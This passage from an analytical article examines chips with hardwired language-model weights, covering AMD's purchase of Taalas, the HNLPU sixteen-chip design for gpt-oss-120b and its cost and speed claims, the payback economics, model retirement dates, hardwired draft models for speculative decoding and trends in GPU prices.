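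That leaves AMD with several options, and xpu.pub lists four. AMD could keep only the engineers, sell hardwired chips as an alternative to its GPUs, combine them with GPUs, or combine them with reprogrammable logic that could patch a model after manufacture. The price suggests that AMD wanted more than the team of about 25 people, but because a large part of it was conditional, it also suggests that AMD was unsure how much the technology would be worth.

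Combining Taalas chips with GPUs would follow Nvidia's approach with Groq. xpu.pub describes a possible system in which GPUs do prefill and Taalas chips do decode. That would work for short conversations, but the KV cache of a long one wouldn't fit in the HC1's SRAM. AMD could instead keep the cache and the attention calculations on GPUs and put only the feed-forward weights, about two-thirds of a model like Llama 3.1 8B, into ROM. Results would then have to cross between chips in every layer, and each crossing would take a microsecond or more, so the system would lose much of the HC1's speed.

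## The HNLPU study: a 120-billion-parameter model wired into sixteen chips

The HC1 holds 8 billion weights on a single chip. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion, so hardwiring it takes many chips, each of which would hold a different part of the model and need its own photomasks. In August 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the chip company Cambricon published a design meant to keep the cost of those masks down. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) describes a system called HNLPU that divides gpt-oss-120b among 16 chips.

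The HNLPU study argues for fixing a model in hardware because one language model now handles translation, coding and question answering, which used to need separate systems. Since the model is flexible, the hardware no longer has to be. The study also points out that leading companies usually deploy only one or a few models of their own. It assumes that a company keeps such a model for about three years and updates its weights once a year.

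### Why the direct approach costs $6 billion

A circuit that multiplies its input by one fixed 4-bit weight and adds the result to a sum takes a little over 200 transistors. A 5-nanometer process fits about 138 million transistors on a square millimeter. At that density, building one such circuit for every weight in gpt-oss-120b would take about 176,000 square millimeters, or more than 200 chips of the largest printable size.

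A photomask covers about one chip. Ordinary chipmakers print the same pattern many times, as Cerebras does across its wafer, so they need only one set of masks. Chips with hardwired weights each have a different pattern and need their own set. A full set of about 70 masks costs around $30 million at 5 nanometers, so masks for 200 different chips would cost over $6 billion.

The smallest features require extreme ultraviolet light, which can't pass through a transparent mask, so manufacturers use reflective masks that cost five to eight times as much. Ordinary deep ultraviolet light is good enough for the coarser wires in a chip's upper layers.

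Masks are cheaper for older manufacturing processes, and Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, puts a full set at $2 to $3 million for a 28-nanometer process. Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Moonwalk* that one-time cost determines whether a custom data-center chip is feasible, and that accelerators will therefore use older processes. An older process wouldn't make the direct approach practical here, because its transistors are several times larger, so the model would need several times as many different chips.

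### Adding first and multiplying once

Liu and colleagues shrink the circuit by changing the order of the arithmetic. Each output of a weight matrix in gpt-oss-120b is a sum of up to 2,880 inputs, each multiplied by a weight. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so many of the inputs are multiplied by the same value. The chip can add those inputs first and multiply the total once.

Suppose there are eight inputs and only four possible weight values:

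- Inputs: 3, 1, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, 1
- Weights: 2, 5, 2, 3, 5, 1, 3, 2

The direct method takes eight multiplications: 6 + 5 + 8 + 6 + 30 + 5 + 21 + 2 = 83. Grouping the inputs by weight takes four:

| Weight value | Inputs with that weight | Sum of inputs | Sum × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 2, 7 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 1, 6 | 7 | 35 |
| Total | | | **83** |

For a full-sized matrix, the number of multiplications per output falls from 2,880 to 16.

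The chip also simplifies the additions by sending each input one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest. To add 3, 4 and 1 (011, 100 and 001 in binary), it counts how many of the three wires carry a 1 in each cycle. The counts are 2, 1 and 1, so the sum is 2×1 + 1×2 + 1×4 = 8.

The route of a wire sets each weight, so no part of this circuit has to store it. To change the second weight from 5 to 3, the designer connects the second input to the counter for 3 instead of the counter for 5. The HC1 probably works in the opposite order, first calculating all 16 possible products of each input and then using each weight to select one.

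The HNLPU study compared three circuits that multiply a vector by a matrix of 131,072 weights. With each weight built into its own multiplier, the circuit took up 14.3 times the area of the SRAM needed to store those weights. With the weights in the wiring, it took up 0.95 times that area, including the arithmetic circuitry. The wired version also used the least energy of the three.

### Sharing most of the masks

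All the wires that depend on the weights are in four upper wiring layers, 8 to 11. The transistors and the wiring below those layers are the same on all 16 chips, so the chips can share the masks used to make them, including all the expensive reflective masks.

The number of inputs per weight value differs from one output to the next, but the counters must be the same for every output. The design gives each output 106 small counters with 32 places each, or 3,392 places for 2,880 inputs. In the worst case, each of the 16 weight values leaves 31 places empty in its last counter, or 496 in total. The inputs and empty places then add up to 3,376, so any set of weights fits.

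Of about 70 masks per chip, 60 are shared and 10 are specific to that chip:

| | Masks | Cost of masks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 full sets | 1,120 | $480 million |
| First model, with shared masks | 220 | $65 million |
| Respin with new weights | 160 | $37 million |

These figures imply that the ten masks unique to each chip cost about $2.3 million in total. Taalas changes only two layers for a new model, but its chip holds far fewer weights.

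A respin works only if the new model has the same architecture. A successor to gpt-oss-120b with wider vectors or more layers would need a new base design and a new set of shared masks. Liu and colleagues list changes to the model's dimensions as future work, along with small adapters like the ones on the HC1.

The researchers put the total one-time cost at $184 million. Masks account for $64.6 million, and the rest pays for wafers, testing, packaging, licensed designs, software and services. A respin would cost $44.3 million in total. They estimate $38 million for Llama 3 8B, not far from the $30 million that Taalas says it spent on the HC1. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, they estimate $462 million, about 12 times the cost of Llama 3 8B for a model 125 times as large.

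### Results from a layout and a simulator

| | HNLPU | Nvidia H100 | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 249,960 | 45 | 2,940 |
| System power (kilowatts) | 6.9 | 1.3 | 23 |
| Tokens per joule | 36 | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Silicon area (square millimeters) | 13,232 | 814 | 46,225 |

Nobody has made an HNLPU chip. The researchers wrote the circuits in a hardware description language, laid them out for a 5-nanometer process with commercial design software, and estimated power from that layout. The layout met its timing target at 1 gigahertz and passed the standard checks manufacturers would require. This is stronger evidence than the HaShiFlex study had, because that study stopped before the physical wiring. The researchers used simulators to estimate the speed of the whole 16-chip system.

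The density claim most needs an independent check. Each chip carries about 7 billion weights in 573 square millimeters, which leaves room for about 11 transistors per weight. Counting the 1s on a group of wires takes nearly one full adder (a circuit that adds three binary digits) per wire. A textbook full adder has 28 transistors, and compact versions have about 14.

The speed per user is also lower than the total throughput suggests. The system works like an assembly line with six stages for each of the model's 36 layers, so it can process tokens from 216 users at once. Its 249,960 tokens per second come to about 1,160 for each user. Cerebras's 2,940 is the speed for one user of its public service, about 2.5 times as fast. The claimed 85-fold lead in throughput compares 216 users on one system with a single user on the other.

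### The H100 baseline

Liu and colleagues measured 45 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b on an H100 and say they tuned each system for its best throughput. Other measurements are far higher. In the Signal65 test, an H200 serving 128 users produced 3,968 output tokens per second, with about as many input tokens as output tokens. An H100 has 70% of the H200's memory bandwidth, so we could reasonably expect about 2,800 for the same work. Even with 8,000-token prompts, which take up much of the GPU's time, the SemiAnalysis results come to about 1,000 output tokens per second per H100.

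The baseline matters because the study's cost comparison depends on it. The researchers compare a rack of eight HNLPU systems with 10,000 H100s over three years. The rack costs $186.2 million without weight updates and $274.8 million with two respins, while the GPUs cost $530.4 million. At 45 tokens per second per GPU, the rack produces 4.44 times as many tokens as all 10,000. This gives the claimed advantages in tokens per dollar:

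4.44 × 530.4 / 186.2 ≈ 12.65 without updates

4.44 × 530.4 / 274.8 ≈ 8.57 with yearly updates

Both advantages shrink in proportion as the H100 gets faster. The table uses the researchers' figure of 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, about what a fully loaded server draws per GPU.

| H100 output (tokens per second) | HNLPU's energy advantage | HNLPU's cost advantage, no updates | HNLPU's cost advantage, yearly updates |
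|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1,047 times | 12.65 times | 8.57 times |
| 385 | 122 times | 1.5 times | none |
| 570 | 83 times | none | GPU 1.5 times cheaper |
| 1,000 | 47 times | GPU 1.8 times cheaper | GPU 2.6 times cheaper |
| 3,000 | 16 times | GPU 5.3 times cheaper | GPU 7.8 times cheaper |

A 16-fold saving in energy would still be large, and HNLPU keeps most of it against any plausible H100 result. But electricity is only about 9% of the H100s' cost over three years, so the saving does little to recover the cost of the masks. The claimed 234-fold cut in carbon emissions also falls to about 16-fold at 3,000 tokens per second, because far fewer GPUs would be needed to match the rack.

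The H100 is also an old baseline. At 200 tokens per second per user, AMD's newer MI355X produces about 3.5 times as many tokens as the H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X*. At 50 tokens per second per user, its tokens cost less than a third as much as the H100's.

### Later systems and the revised estimate

A second rack would cost less, however, because the owner would not pay the one-time cost again. A respin costs $44.3 million, of which masks are $36.9 million, leaving about $7.4 million for making, testing and packaging the chips. With $2 million for servers and networking, plus electricity, a second rack would cost roughly $10 million over three years.

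That rack would produce about 2 million tokens per second. Matching it would take 2,000 H100s at 1,000 tokens per second each, or about 670 at 3,000. At the researchers' prices, those GPUs would cost $106 million or $35 million over three years. That is 4 to 11 times as much as the second rack, but less than the first.

However, every rack runs only gpt-oss-120b. One rack running all day would generate about 170 billion tokens, so keeping two racks busy would require demand for about 340 billion tokens a day from that model.

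Liu and colleagues revised the study in January 2026. They put the one-time cost at $59 to $124 million and compare HNLPU with an H100 cluster of the size OpenAI operates. They report that HNLPU produces 42 to 80 times as many tokens per dollar with yearly updates. The speed claims are unchanged, including 45 tokens per second for the H100. With the same correction, the new advantage disappears when an H100 reaches somewhere between 1,900 and 3,600 tokens per second. If an H100 produced 1,000 tokens per second, HNLPU would still produce about 2 to 4 times as many tokens per dollar.

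The revised result is more believable because it spreads the cost of the masks over more output, but it applies only to an operator with enormous demand for one model.

### Where the remaining power goes

The layout gives a breakdown of what a chip with hardwired weights still spends its power on:

| Part of one chip | Area (square millimeters) | Power (watts) | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
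| Hardwired weights and their arithmetic | 573 | 77 | 25% |
| On-chip memory, mainly for the KV cache | 136 | 86 | 28% |
| Connection to HBM | 52 | 63 | 20% |
| Links to the other chips | 38 | 50 | 16% |
| Attention and other arithmetic | 28 | 33 | 11% |
| Total | 827 | 308 | 100% |

Three-quarters of the chip's power goes to attention, memory and links, which a programmable chip also needs. Even if the hardwired array used no energy, the chip would draw only a quarter less power.

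The array is less energy-efficient than one might expect. Across 16 chips, it draws about 1,230 watts while handling 1.3 quadrillion active weights per second, or about 1 picojoule per weight. That is slightly more than the 0.8 picojoules or so needed to read a 4-bit weight from a small SRAM and do a 16-bit multiply-add, according to the 7-nanometer figures used earlier for the energy budget. Much of the array's power probably goes to leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are idle. The array still uses far less energy than fetching each weight from HBM for a single user.

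The KV cache also limits the design. For gpt-oss-120b, the cache takes up to 73,728 bytes per token at 16 bits. The 16 chips have 5.1 gigabytes of on-chip memory for it, enough for only about 320 tokens per user with 216 users. The study tested sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so most of the cache must be stored in HBM even at that length.

Longer conversations would slow the system sharply. At 100,000 tokens of context, the chips would read up to 7.4 gigabytes of cache for each token they write. If each chip's HBM were as fast as an H200's, total throughput could fall from 249,960 tokens per second to about 10,000. Sixteen H200s would have the same limit, because nearly all their memory traffic at that context length also comes from the cache.

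### Idle experts

In each layer of gpt-oss-120b, a token passes through only 4 of the 128 experts. The experts hold about 98% of the model's weights, so about 96% of the hardwired array is idle at any moment. This idle part takes up about two-thirds of each chip's total area.

More users can't fill the gap. Tokens pass through a layer's circuits one after another, and each token again needs only four experts.

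The idle silicon does keep the chip cool. The researchers credit the array's low power to the small number of active experts. If a model of the same size used every weight for every token, the array could draw up to about 20 times as much power at the same speed, or well over a kilowatt per chip, so the design would have to run much more slowly.

A dense model of that size would use a hardwired chip's area well but overheat the chip. A mixture-of-experts model makes the chip easy to cool, but it wastes most of the area.

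### A hardwired chip for a laptop

Li, a computer scientist at Oklahoma Christian University, proposes hardwired weights for laptops and other small devices, where one person uses the model and batching isn't possible. Like HaShiFlex, the design replaces multipliers with shifted wires and adders, but its weights don't have to be powers of two. For example, multiplying by 0.375 takes one adder, because 0.375 is ¼ + ⅛, and multiplying by 7 takes one subtraction, because 7 is 8 − 1.

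Li estimates that a general 8-bit multiply-add circuit needs 1,180 logic gates and a fixed one needs 243, or 4.85 times fewer. The conservative estimate, which allows for wiring overhead, is 1.62 times.

Li also tested the idea on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure. With 64 multiplications side by side, the general version used 1.81 times as much logic as the fixed one. A small complete network with 16,384 weights didn't fit on the FPGA, because it needed 15 times as much logic as a version that stores its weights and reuses a few multipliers. This roughly agrees with the 14-fold area penalty in the HNLPU study for giving each weight its own multiplier.

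The area estimate is the weakest part of the proposal. Li calculates that TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, would fit on a 520-square-millimeter chip made with a 28-nanometer process. That leaves about half a square micrometer per weight, enough for about one logic gate rather than 243. Li gets this estimate by treating the weights as dense read-only memory, but the 4.85-fold figure describes a different circuit.

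Li estimates a 50-fold energy saving over a GPU, with 4 picojoules per weight instead of 201. Most of the GPU's energy goes to reading each weight from memory for a single user. Verma's H100, with 64 users sharing those reads, used about 11 picojoules per weight. The single-user comparison is fair for a laptop, but the laptop's own processor would still have to do the attention calculations and store the KV cache. Including that work, Li estimates a 10- to 15-fold saving and a realistic speed of 10 to 20 tokens per second.

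At 28 nanometers, the masks are cheap enough for consumer products. They add about $250 to each device if a company sells 10,000 and $25 if it sells 100,000. Li suggests this approach for products whose models change every year or two, but acknowledges that Llama 3.1 appeared only three months after Llama 3.

### Putting the whole calculation into the hardware

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, agree that large general-purpose models make fixed hardware worth building, perhaps with a new version each year. But they argue that read-only weights solve only part of the problem, because attention still has to move the KV cache and multiply numbers that change with every token. The HNLPU power breakdown supports this argument.

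They propose to let a physical process, rather than digital circuits, do the whole calculation. Their main example is a block of glass whose structure varies from point to point, with about one cubic micrometer for each weight. Pulses of light carry the input in at one end, the glass changes them as they travel, and detectors read the result at the other end. The light has to be intense enough for the glass to respond nonlinearly, because layers with no nonlinear step between them can do no more than a single matrix.

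Wright and colleagues estimate that a model with a trillion weights would need a glass fiber one meter long and one millimeter thick, and would use about 100 microjoules per pass, compared with about 1 joule on digital chips. The glass fiber's energy use grows more slowly than the model because most of the energy goes to getting light in and data out.

These estimates are for a device that nobody has designed in detail. The researchers call their figures for the surrounding electronics rough guesses, probably not accurate to within a factor of ten. They also considered grids of fixed resistors, a more conventional way to multiply by fixed weights, but left them out of the estimates because the energy use depended too heavily on assumptions about the wires.

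Attention is an open problem for the glass as well. Wright and colleagues suggest that light passing through the material could in principle perform attention, but they don't know which features of a transformer would carry over. The glass might need a different model architecture, and training the model would require simulating the physics of the glass, which takes a great deal of computation. Small differences between copies could also force the maker to adjust each one after manufacture.

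## How many tokens a single-model chip must serve to pay for itself

A hardwired chip has to earn back its one-time cost before people stop using its model. The HNLPU design looked much better when its researchers assumed a larger operator. A few numbers determine how large the operator must be.

### The payback condition

Suppose an operator can already run the model on GPUs for g dollars per token, and this cost falls at a steady yearly rate r as GPUs and software improve. After t years a GPU token costs g × e^(−rt). A token from the fixed chip costs h, which covers electricity, servers and the manufacture of each chip, and stays the same because the chip doesn't change. A token served at time t therefore saves g × e^(−rt) − h. Adding up the savings on V tokens a year over T years gives the condition for the chip to pay for itself:

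one-time cost ≤ V × [g(1 − e^(−rT))/r − hT]

The first part of the bracket is the GPU cost of serving one token a year for T years, and the second is the fixed chip's cost for the same tokens. If GPU costs don't fall, the first part is gT.

Take the HNLPU study's $44.3 million for a respin. Let a million tokens cost 10 cents on GPUs and 1 cent on the fixed chip, and let the model last one year. If GPU costs hold steady, every million tokens saves 9 cents, so the chip needs about 492 trillion tokens to break even. If GPU costs halve during the year, r is 0.693 and the average GPU cost drops to about 7.2 cents:

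0.10 × (1 − 0.5) / 0.693 ≈ 0.072

The saving shrinks to 6.2 cents per million and the requirement rises to about 713 trillion tokens.

One HNLPU system running nonstop would produce about 7.9 trillion tokens a year, so the operator would need 62 systems in the first case and 90 in the second. Each system handles 216 users at a time, so keeping even 62 systems busy would take more than 13,000 simultaneous users around the clock.

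On GPUs, 492 trillion tokens would cost $49 million, about the yearly cost of 4,600 H200s at SemiAnalysis's $1.22 an hour. For an operator who spends much less than that on a single model, a respin wouldn't pay for itself on these terms. A first design, which the study prices at $184 million, would break even at a GPU bill of about $200 million if GPU costs hold steady, or $300 million at today's prices if GPU costs halve.

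### Changing the model's life and the price of GPUs

The table gives the tokens per year, in trillions, that the $44.3 million respin needs.

| Years in use | GPU cost stays at 10 cents | GPU cost halves every year | GPU cost falls to a tenth every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 984 | 1,189 | 1,794 |
| 1 | 492 | 713 | 1,523 |
| 2 | 246 | 502 | – |
| 3 | 164 | 460 | – |

If GPU costs stay constant, a model that lasts three times as long needs a third of the yearly traffic. If GPU costs halve every year, keeping the model for a third year hardly lowers the traffic needed, because by then a token costs little more on a GPU than on the fixed chip. The two costs become equal after ln(g/h)/r years, which is 3.3 years here, and the chip needs at least about 459 trillion tokens a year however long the model lasts. If GPU costs fall to a tenth every year, the costs become equal after one year and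 the chip saves nothing after that, which is why those entries are dashes.

The 10-cent figure for GPUs may also be too high, because a GPU reads a prompt much more cheaply than it writes an answer. In the HNLPU design described by Liu and colleagues, prompt tokens pass through the same pipeline as output tokens, 216 at a time, so reading a token takes as much of the machine's capacity as writing one. In SemiAnalysis's test, where about eight in nine tokens are input, an H100 costs 3.6 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together, at 50 tokens per second per user. At that cost, the respin needs about 1,700 trillion tokens a year to pay for itself, even if GPU costs never fall. AMD's MI355X costs less than a third as much per token as the H100 at the same speed. That is close to the fixed chip's 1 cent per million tokens, so there is almost nothing to save.

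### Idle chips and the cost of making them

V is the number of tokens people request, and demand rises and falls during the day. By the study's figures for power and prices, electricity is only about 0.1 cents of h. The other 0.9 cents covers chips and servers, which cost the same whether or not they are busy. The table shows how this affects a one-year model.

| Share of capacity in use | Fixed chip's cost per million tokens | Systems needed, steady GPU cost | Systems needed, GPU cost halving |
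|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 cents | 62 | 90 |
| 50% | 1.9 cents | 139 | 212 |
| 30% | 3.1 cents | about 270 | about 455 |
| 10% | 9.1 cents | about 6,200 | never pays back |

GPUs sit idle too, but an operator can move them to another model or to training overnight, which isn't possible with a hardwired chip.

The 0.9 cents would be hard to meet, because it allows only about $71,000 a year per system for 16 large chips, their HBM and a server. A respin includes about $7.4 million for wafers, testing and packaging. If that buys the chips for only one rack of eight systems, and the model lasts one year, the chips alone cost about 12 cents per million tokens. That is more than the GPU's total cost, so no amount of traffic would repay the masks. The true figure may be much lower, because a factory usually processes wafers in batches of about 25. Sixteen different chips would need at least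 16 batches, which would yield enough chips for hundreds of systems. Whether the design can make money depends on the price of extra chips, which Liu and colleagues don't give separately.

### A respin with two masks

Taalas's approach would need to serve far fewer tokens to pay for a new model, if its claims hold. The HC1 changes two mask layers for each new model, while HNLPU changes ten on each of 16 chips. By the HNLPU study's figures, each chip-specific mask costs roughly $230,000, so two would cost under half a million dollars. The $1 million used here for a respin, including wafers and testing, is an invented figure because Taalas hasn't published one.

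The Kaitchup puts the HC1's cost at 0.75 cents per million tokens, and an H200 with a full batch costs about 3 cents per million for the same model. At those costs, the respin must serve 44 trillion tokens a year to pay for itself if GPU costs stay steady, or 71 trillion if GPU costs halve. One HC1 running all the time produces about 0.54 trillion tokens a year, so 83 to 132 cards would be enough.

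The $30 million that Taalas spent on the HC1 is harder to recover. On the same assumptions, it takes about 1,330 trillion tokens, or 2,500 cards running for a year. The 0.75 cents per million tokens also has to cover the card itself, which may be useful for only one year. After electricity, that leaves about $3,800 for each card, which seems possible for a card without HBM.

Futurum Group's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* suggests that how quickly a single-model chip can be made may matter more than whether it can outlast its model. A two-month turnaround uses up less of the model's life than a longer one. If the chips arrive two months into a one-year life and GPU costs halve over that year, the HNLPU-style respin must serve tokens at a rate of about 920 trillion a year to pay for itself, instead of 713 trillion.

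### How long models stay in service

Developers publish the shutdown dates of their models. Many model names in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar OpenAI page include the release date, and subtracting it from the shutdown date gives how long the model was, or will be, available. The Google figures come from two versions of its own table.

| Model | Available from | Shutdown | Months |
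|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | January 2027 | 30 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | October 2026 at the earliest | at least 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
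| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | April 2027 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (second version) | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |

A life of 12 to 30 months is shorter than the three years that Liu and colleagues assume for a production model, although their plan includes new weights every year. Anthropic says it has deprecated most of its models around a year after release.

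Shutdown dates probably overstate how long a model is useful to a chip owner, because most users leave before the end. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (ypyl, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, reports that GPT-4o accounted for only 0.1% of daily ChatGPT traffic by January 2026. OpenAI kept the model available to developers for another year. Developers' use may fade more slowly because they have built software around the model, but the formula requires V tokens in every year of T, including the last.

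New versions also arrive quickly. The earliest retirement date Anthropic gives for each current model appears to be one year after its release. If so, it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 4.7 in April, 4.8 in May, 5 in July and 5.5 in September. If Anthropic had sent Taalas the weights of Opus 4.7 on release day and received the chips two months later, Opus 4.8 would already have been out. These dates don't fit well with The Next Platform's argument for hardwired chips that the time between major releases is lengthening.

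A developer could do better by sending the weights to the factory before release, but it would have to freeze the model two months early and give up any last improvements.

A hardwired model may also stay in service longer than these dates suggest. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping them available. On GPUs, every old model takes capacity from a new one. A hardwired chip can't run the new model, so shutting the old one down frees only power and rack space. The operator should keep it running as long as its tokens cost less than a GPU's, which is up to 3.3 years in the worked example.

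### How many tokens large providers serve

Google is the easiest large provider to check, because it reports its volumes. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that Google was processing 3,200 trillion tokens a month, up from 480 trillion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, Google processes the 713 trillion tokens of the harder case in about a week.

That total includes Google's own products. Outside developers who call its models directly account for a smaller but fast-growing part:

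| Reported | Tokens per minute through Google's model APIs |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 10 billion |
| Spring 2026 | 16 billion |
| July 2026 | 22 billion |
| October 2026 | nearly 32 billion |

The first two figures are in Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), the third is in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and the last is in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). At the October rate, developers alone would use about 16.8 quadrillion tokens a year. One model with 5% of that traffic would serve more than 713 trillion.

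Growing demand makes payback easier. If demand for a model doubled over the year while the GPU cost per token halved, the operator's GPU bill would stay level, and the respin would pay for itself at a starting rate of about 520 trillion tokens a year instead of 713 trillion.

These totals aren't broken down by model, and the breakdown matters more than the sum. Google's volume covers models of several sizes and probably includes input as well as output tokens. In long agent sessions, most of the input is already in a KV cache, so the token count greatly overstates the work a hardwired chip could take over. The GPT-4o figure suggests that use concentrates on a few current models, since almost everyone in ChatGPT had moved off an older one. This concentration raises V while a model is current, but nearly all of that volume disappears soon after users move to a newer model.

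Demand for tokens also limits how many chips a small model could use. The Next Platform suggests that orders of a few hundred thousand to a few million Taalas chips might make sense. But 100,000 HC1 cards would produce about 54 quadrillion tokens a year, more than Google would process in a year at its May rate. Orders that large would make sense only for models that each need dozens of cards.

### Good enough models, training budgets and leftover stock

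Some work doesn't need the newest model. Sorting support tickets or pulling dates out of documents may go on for years with a model that was good enough at the start, and a company that has tested its software with one model may prefer not to change. Two of the longest-lived entries in the table, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3, are small, cheap models of the kind that does such work. (GPT-5.4 nano, also small, gets only 12 months.)

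The GPU's cost also falls fastest on tasks like these. If the task stays the same while models improve, an operator can switch to a smaller model that does it equally well, so g falls even on the same GPUs. The hardwired chip keeps running the older, larger model. A long T for easy work therefore tends to come with a high r, and the first table shows that extra years add little value when r is high.

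Paresh Kharya of Taalas offered a different defense to The Next Platform, saying that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customized chips for it in reasonable volumes. This may well be true, but the developer pays for training whichever chip runs the model, so the comparison that matters is between the cost of the respin and the GPU bill. The training budget is mostly useful as a hint about demand, because a company that spends billions on a model expects a great many people to use it.

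An operator that orders enough hardwired chips to break even in a year at 713 trillion tokens, with GPU costs halving, would lose about $21 million if a better model replaced the old one after six months. By then it would have saved about $27 million, against $44.3 million for the respin, and spent up to $3 million more on chips and servers for the remaining six months. GPUs could run the new model once the operator loaded its weights.

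A startup that sells cards built for an open model bears this risk, because it has to guess how long customers will want that model. A developer that orders chips for its own model can commit to a long T, because it decides when to retire the model. If hardwired chips appear in large numbers at all, I expect developers to order them first, for their own models, because only the developer controls both the weights and the retirement date.

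A flaw found after manufacture can also cut T short. On GPUs, a developer can retrain a model that leaks private data or gives dangerous answers, and replace the weights within days. The owner of an HC1 can change only the context window size and the small adapters, according to CNX Software (2026). An adapter might teach the model to refuse a kind of request, and separate software can filter inputs and outputs, but the flaw stays in the weights. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but makes an exception for safety or compliance problems. An operator with 90 systems built for one model would have a strong reason not to retire it early, even for such problems.

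Jon Peddie Research describes a proposal by the commentator Yao Jinxin to hardwire only the expert weights of a mixture-of-experts model and leave attention and the KV cache to a programmable accelerator. That would ease the memory problem of long conversations, but it would have little effect on T, because a new version of the model normally changes the experts too.

### A fixed draft model for a changeable large one

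Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, offers a better hedge against the hardwired model becoming outdated. If the small model is hardwired and the large one runs on GPUs, the operator can replace the large model at any time. Flaws in the small model only slow generation, since the large model rejects any drafted token that fails its check.

The HC1's speed would suit this job. Suppose a large model on GPUs takes 29 milliseconds per pass, or 35 tokens per second, the setting Erdil's cost model recommends for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.1 8B drafts the tokens, and the large model accepts 80% of them unless the table gives another rate.

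| How the system drafts | Time to draft | Tokens per pass | Tokens per second for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drafting | – | 1 | 35 |
| H200, 4 tokens | 17 ms | 2.95 | 64 |
| HC1, 4 tokens | 0.2 ms | 2.95 | 102 |
| HC1, 16 tokens | 0.9 ms | 4.86 | 165 |
| HC1, 4 tokens, 50% accepted | 0.2 ms | 1.88 | 65 |

The last row covers an outdated draft model. If a new large model accepted only half of the draft model's tokens, the old HC1 would still do as well as a GPU with an up-to-date draft model.

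These speeds leave out the work of checking draft tokens. Finn notes in *Adaptive speculative decoding* that draft tokens use compute even when they are accepted. With drafts of 16 tokens, the large model checks about 3.3 tokens for every one it keeps, compared with 1.4 for drafts of four. On a GPU with a full batch, the extra checks use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise serve other users. NVIDIA's *Co-Designing AI Models Using Speculative Decoding for Faster LLM Inference* therefore recommends longer drafts when the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity, as long as they don't add to the load from the KV cache.

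Drafting and checking also have to wait for each other, a problem that *Talon*, by Gao, Xie and colleagues, tries to solve. With a hardwired draft model, the GPU hardly has to wait, but the draft chip is idle during each check. Serving one user with 16-token drafts, the chip would be busy about 3% of the time. It could draft for other users during the gaps, but the HC1's on-chip memory holds only a few short conversations.

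The hedge has two further limits. The draft model and the large model normally have to share a vocabulary, so a developer that changes how it splits text into tokens makes the old draft chip useless. Also, the trend in 2026 is toward draft models made for one specific large model. AMD reported in June that the biggest gain in its work on MiniMax-M3, a large model from the Chinese company MiniMax, came from pairing it with a lightweight draft model built for it. Because that draft model is software, AMD can train another for the next release. An owner of hardwired chips could perhaps retune the fixed draft model with an adapter, but nobody appears to have published a test of this, or of any hardwired draft model.

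In the payback formula, a chip with a fixed draft model gets a longer T but a much smaller g, because it takes over only the drafting. Llama 3.1 8B costs about 3 cents per million tokens on a busy H200, while Erdil puts the 405-billion-weight model it would assist at $6.54. Cheaper drafting hardly changes the total, so the chip would have to pay for itself with revenue from customers who pay more for faster answers. It would also compete with the Groq racks that Nvidia already sells for drafting, which can load a new small model whenever the large one changes.

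## The price of AI compute and whether it will keep falling

The faster the price of GPU tokens falls, the weaker the case for a chip built for one AI model. Forecasts often mix up three prices that can move in opposite directions: the purchase price of a chip's arithmetic, the hourly rent for a given GPU, and the cost of an answer of a given quality.

| What is measured | Trend | Period |
|---|---|---|
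| Peak arithmetic per dollar spent on new AI chips | Up 49% a year | Early 2023 to late 2025 |
| Rent of an H100 on a one-year contract | Up from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour | October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score | Down 5- to 10-fold a year | April 2024 to November 2025 |

### Arithmetic per dollar

The research group Epoch AI estimates the average peak performance per dollar spent on AI chips in each quarter. After inflation, this figure grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the same rate.

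Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still ordering H100s, then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar over nine years, which also works out to 49% a year. An older Epoch AI study found slower growth, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.1 to 3 years depending on which GPUs it counted.

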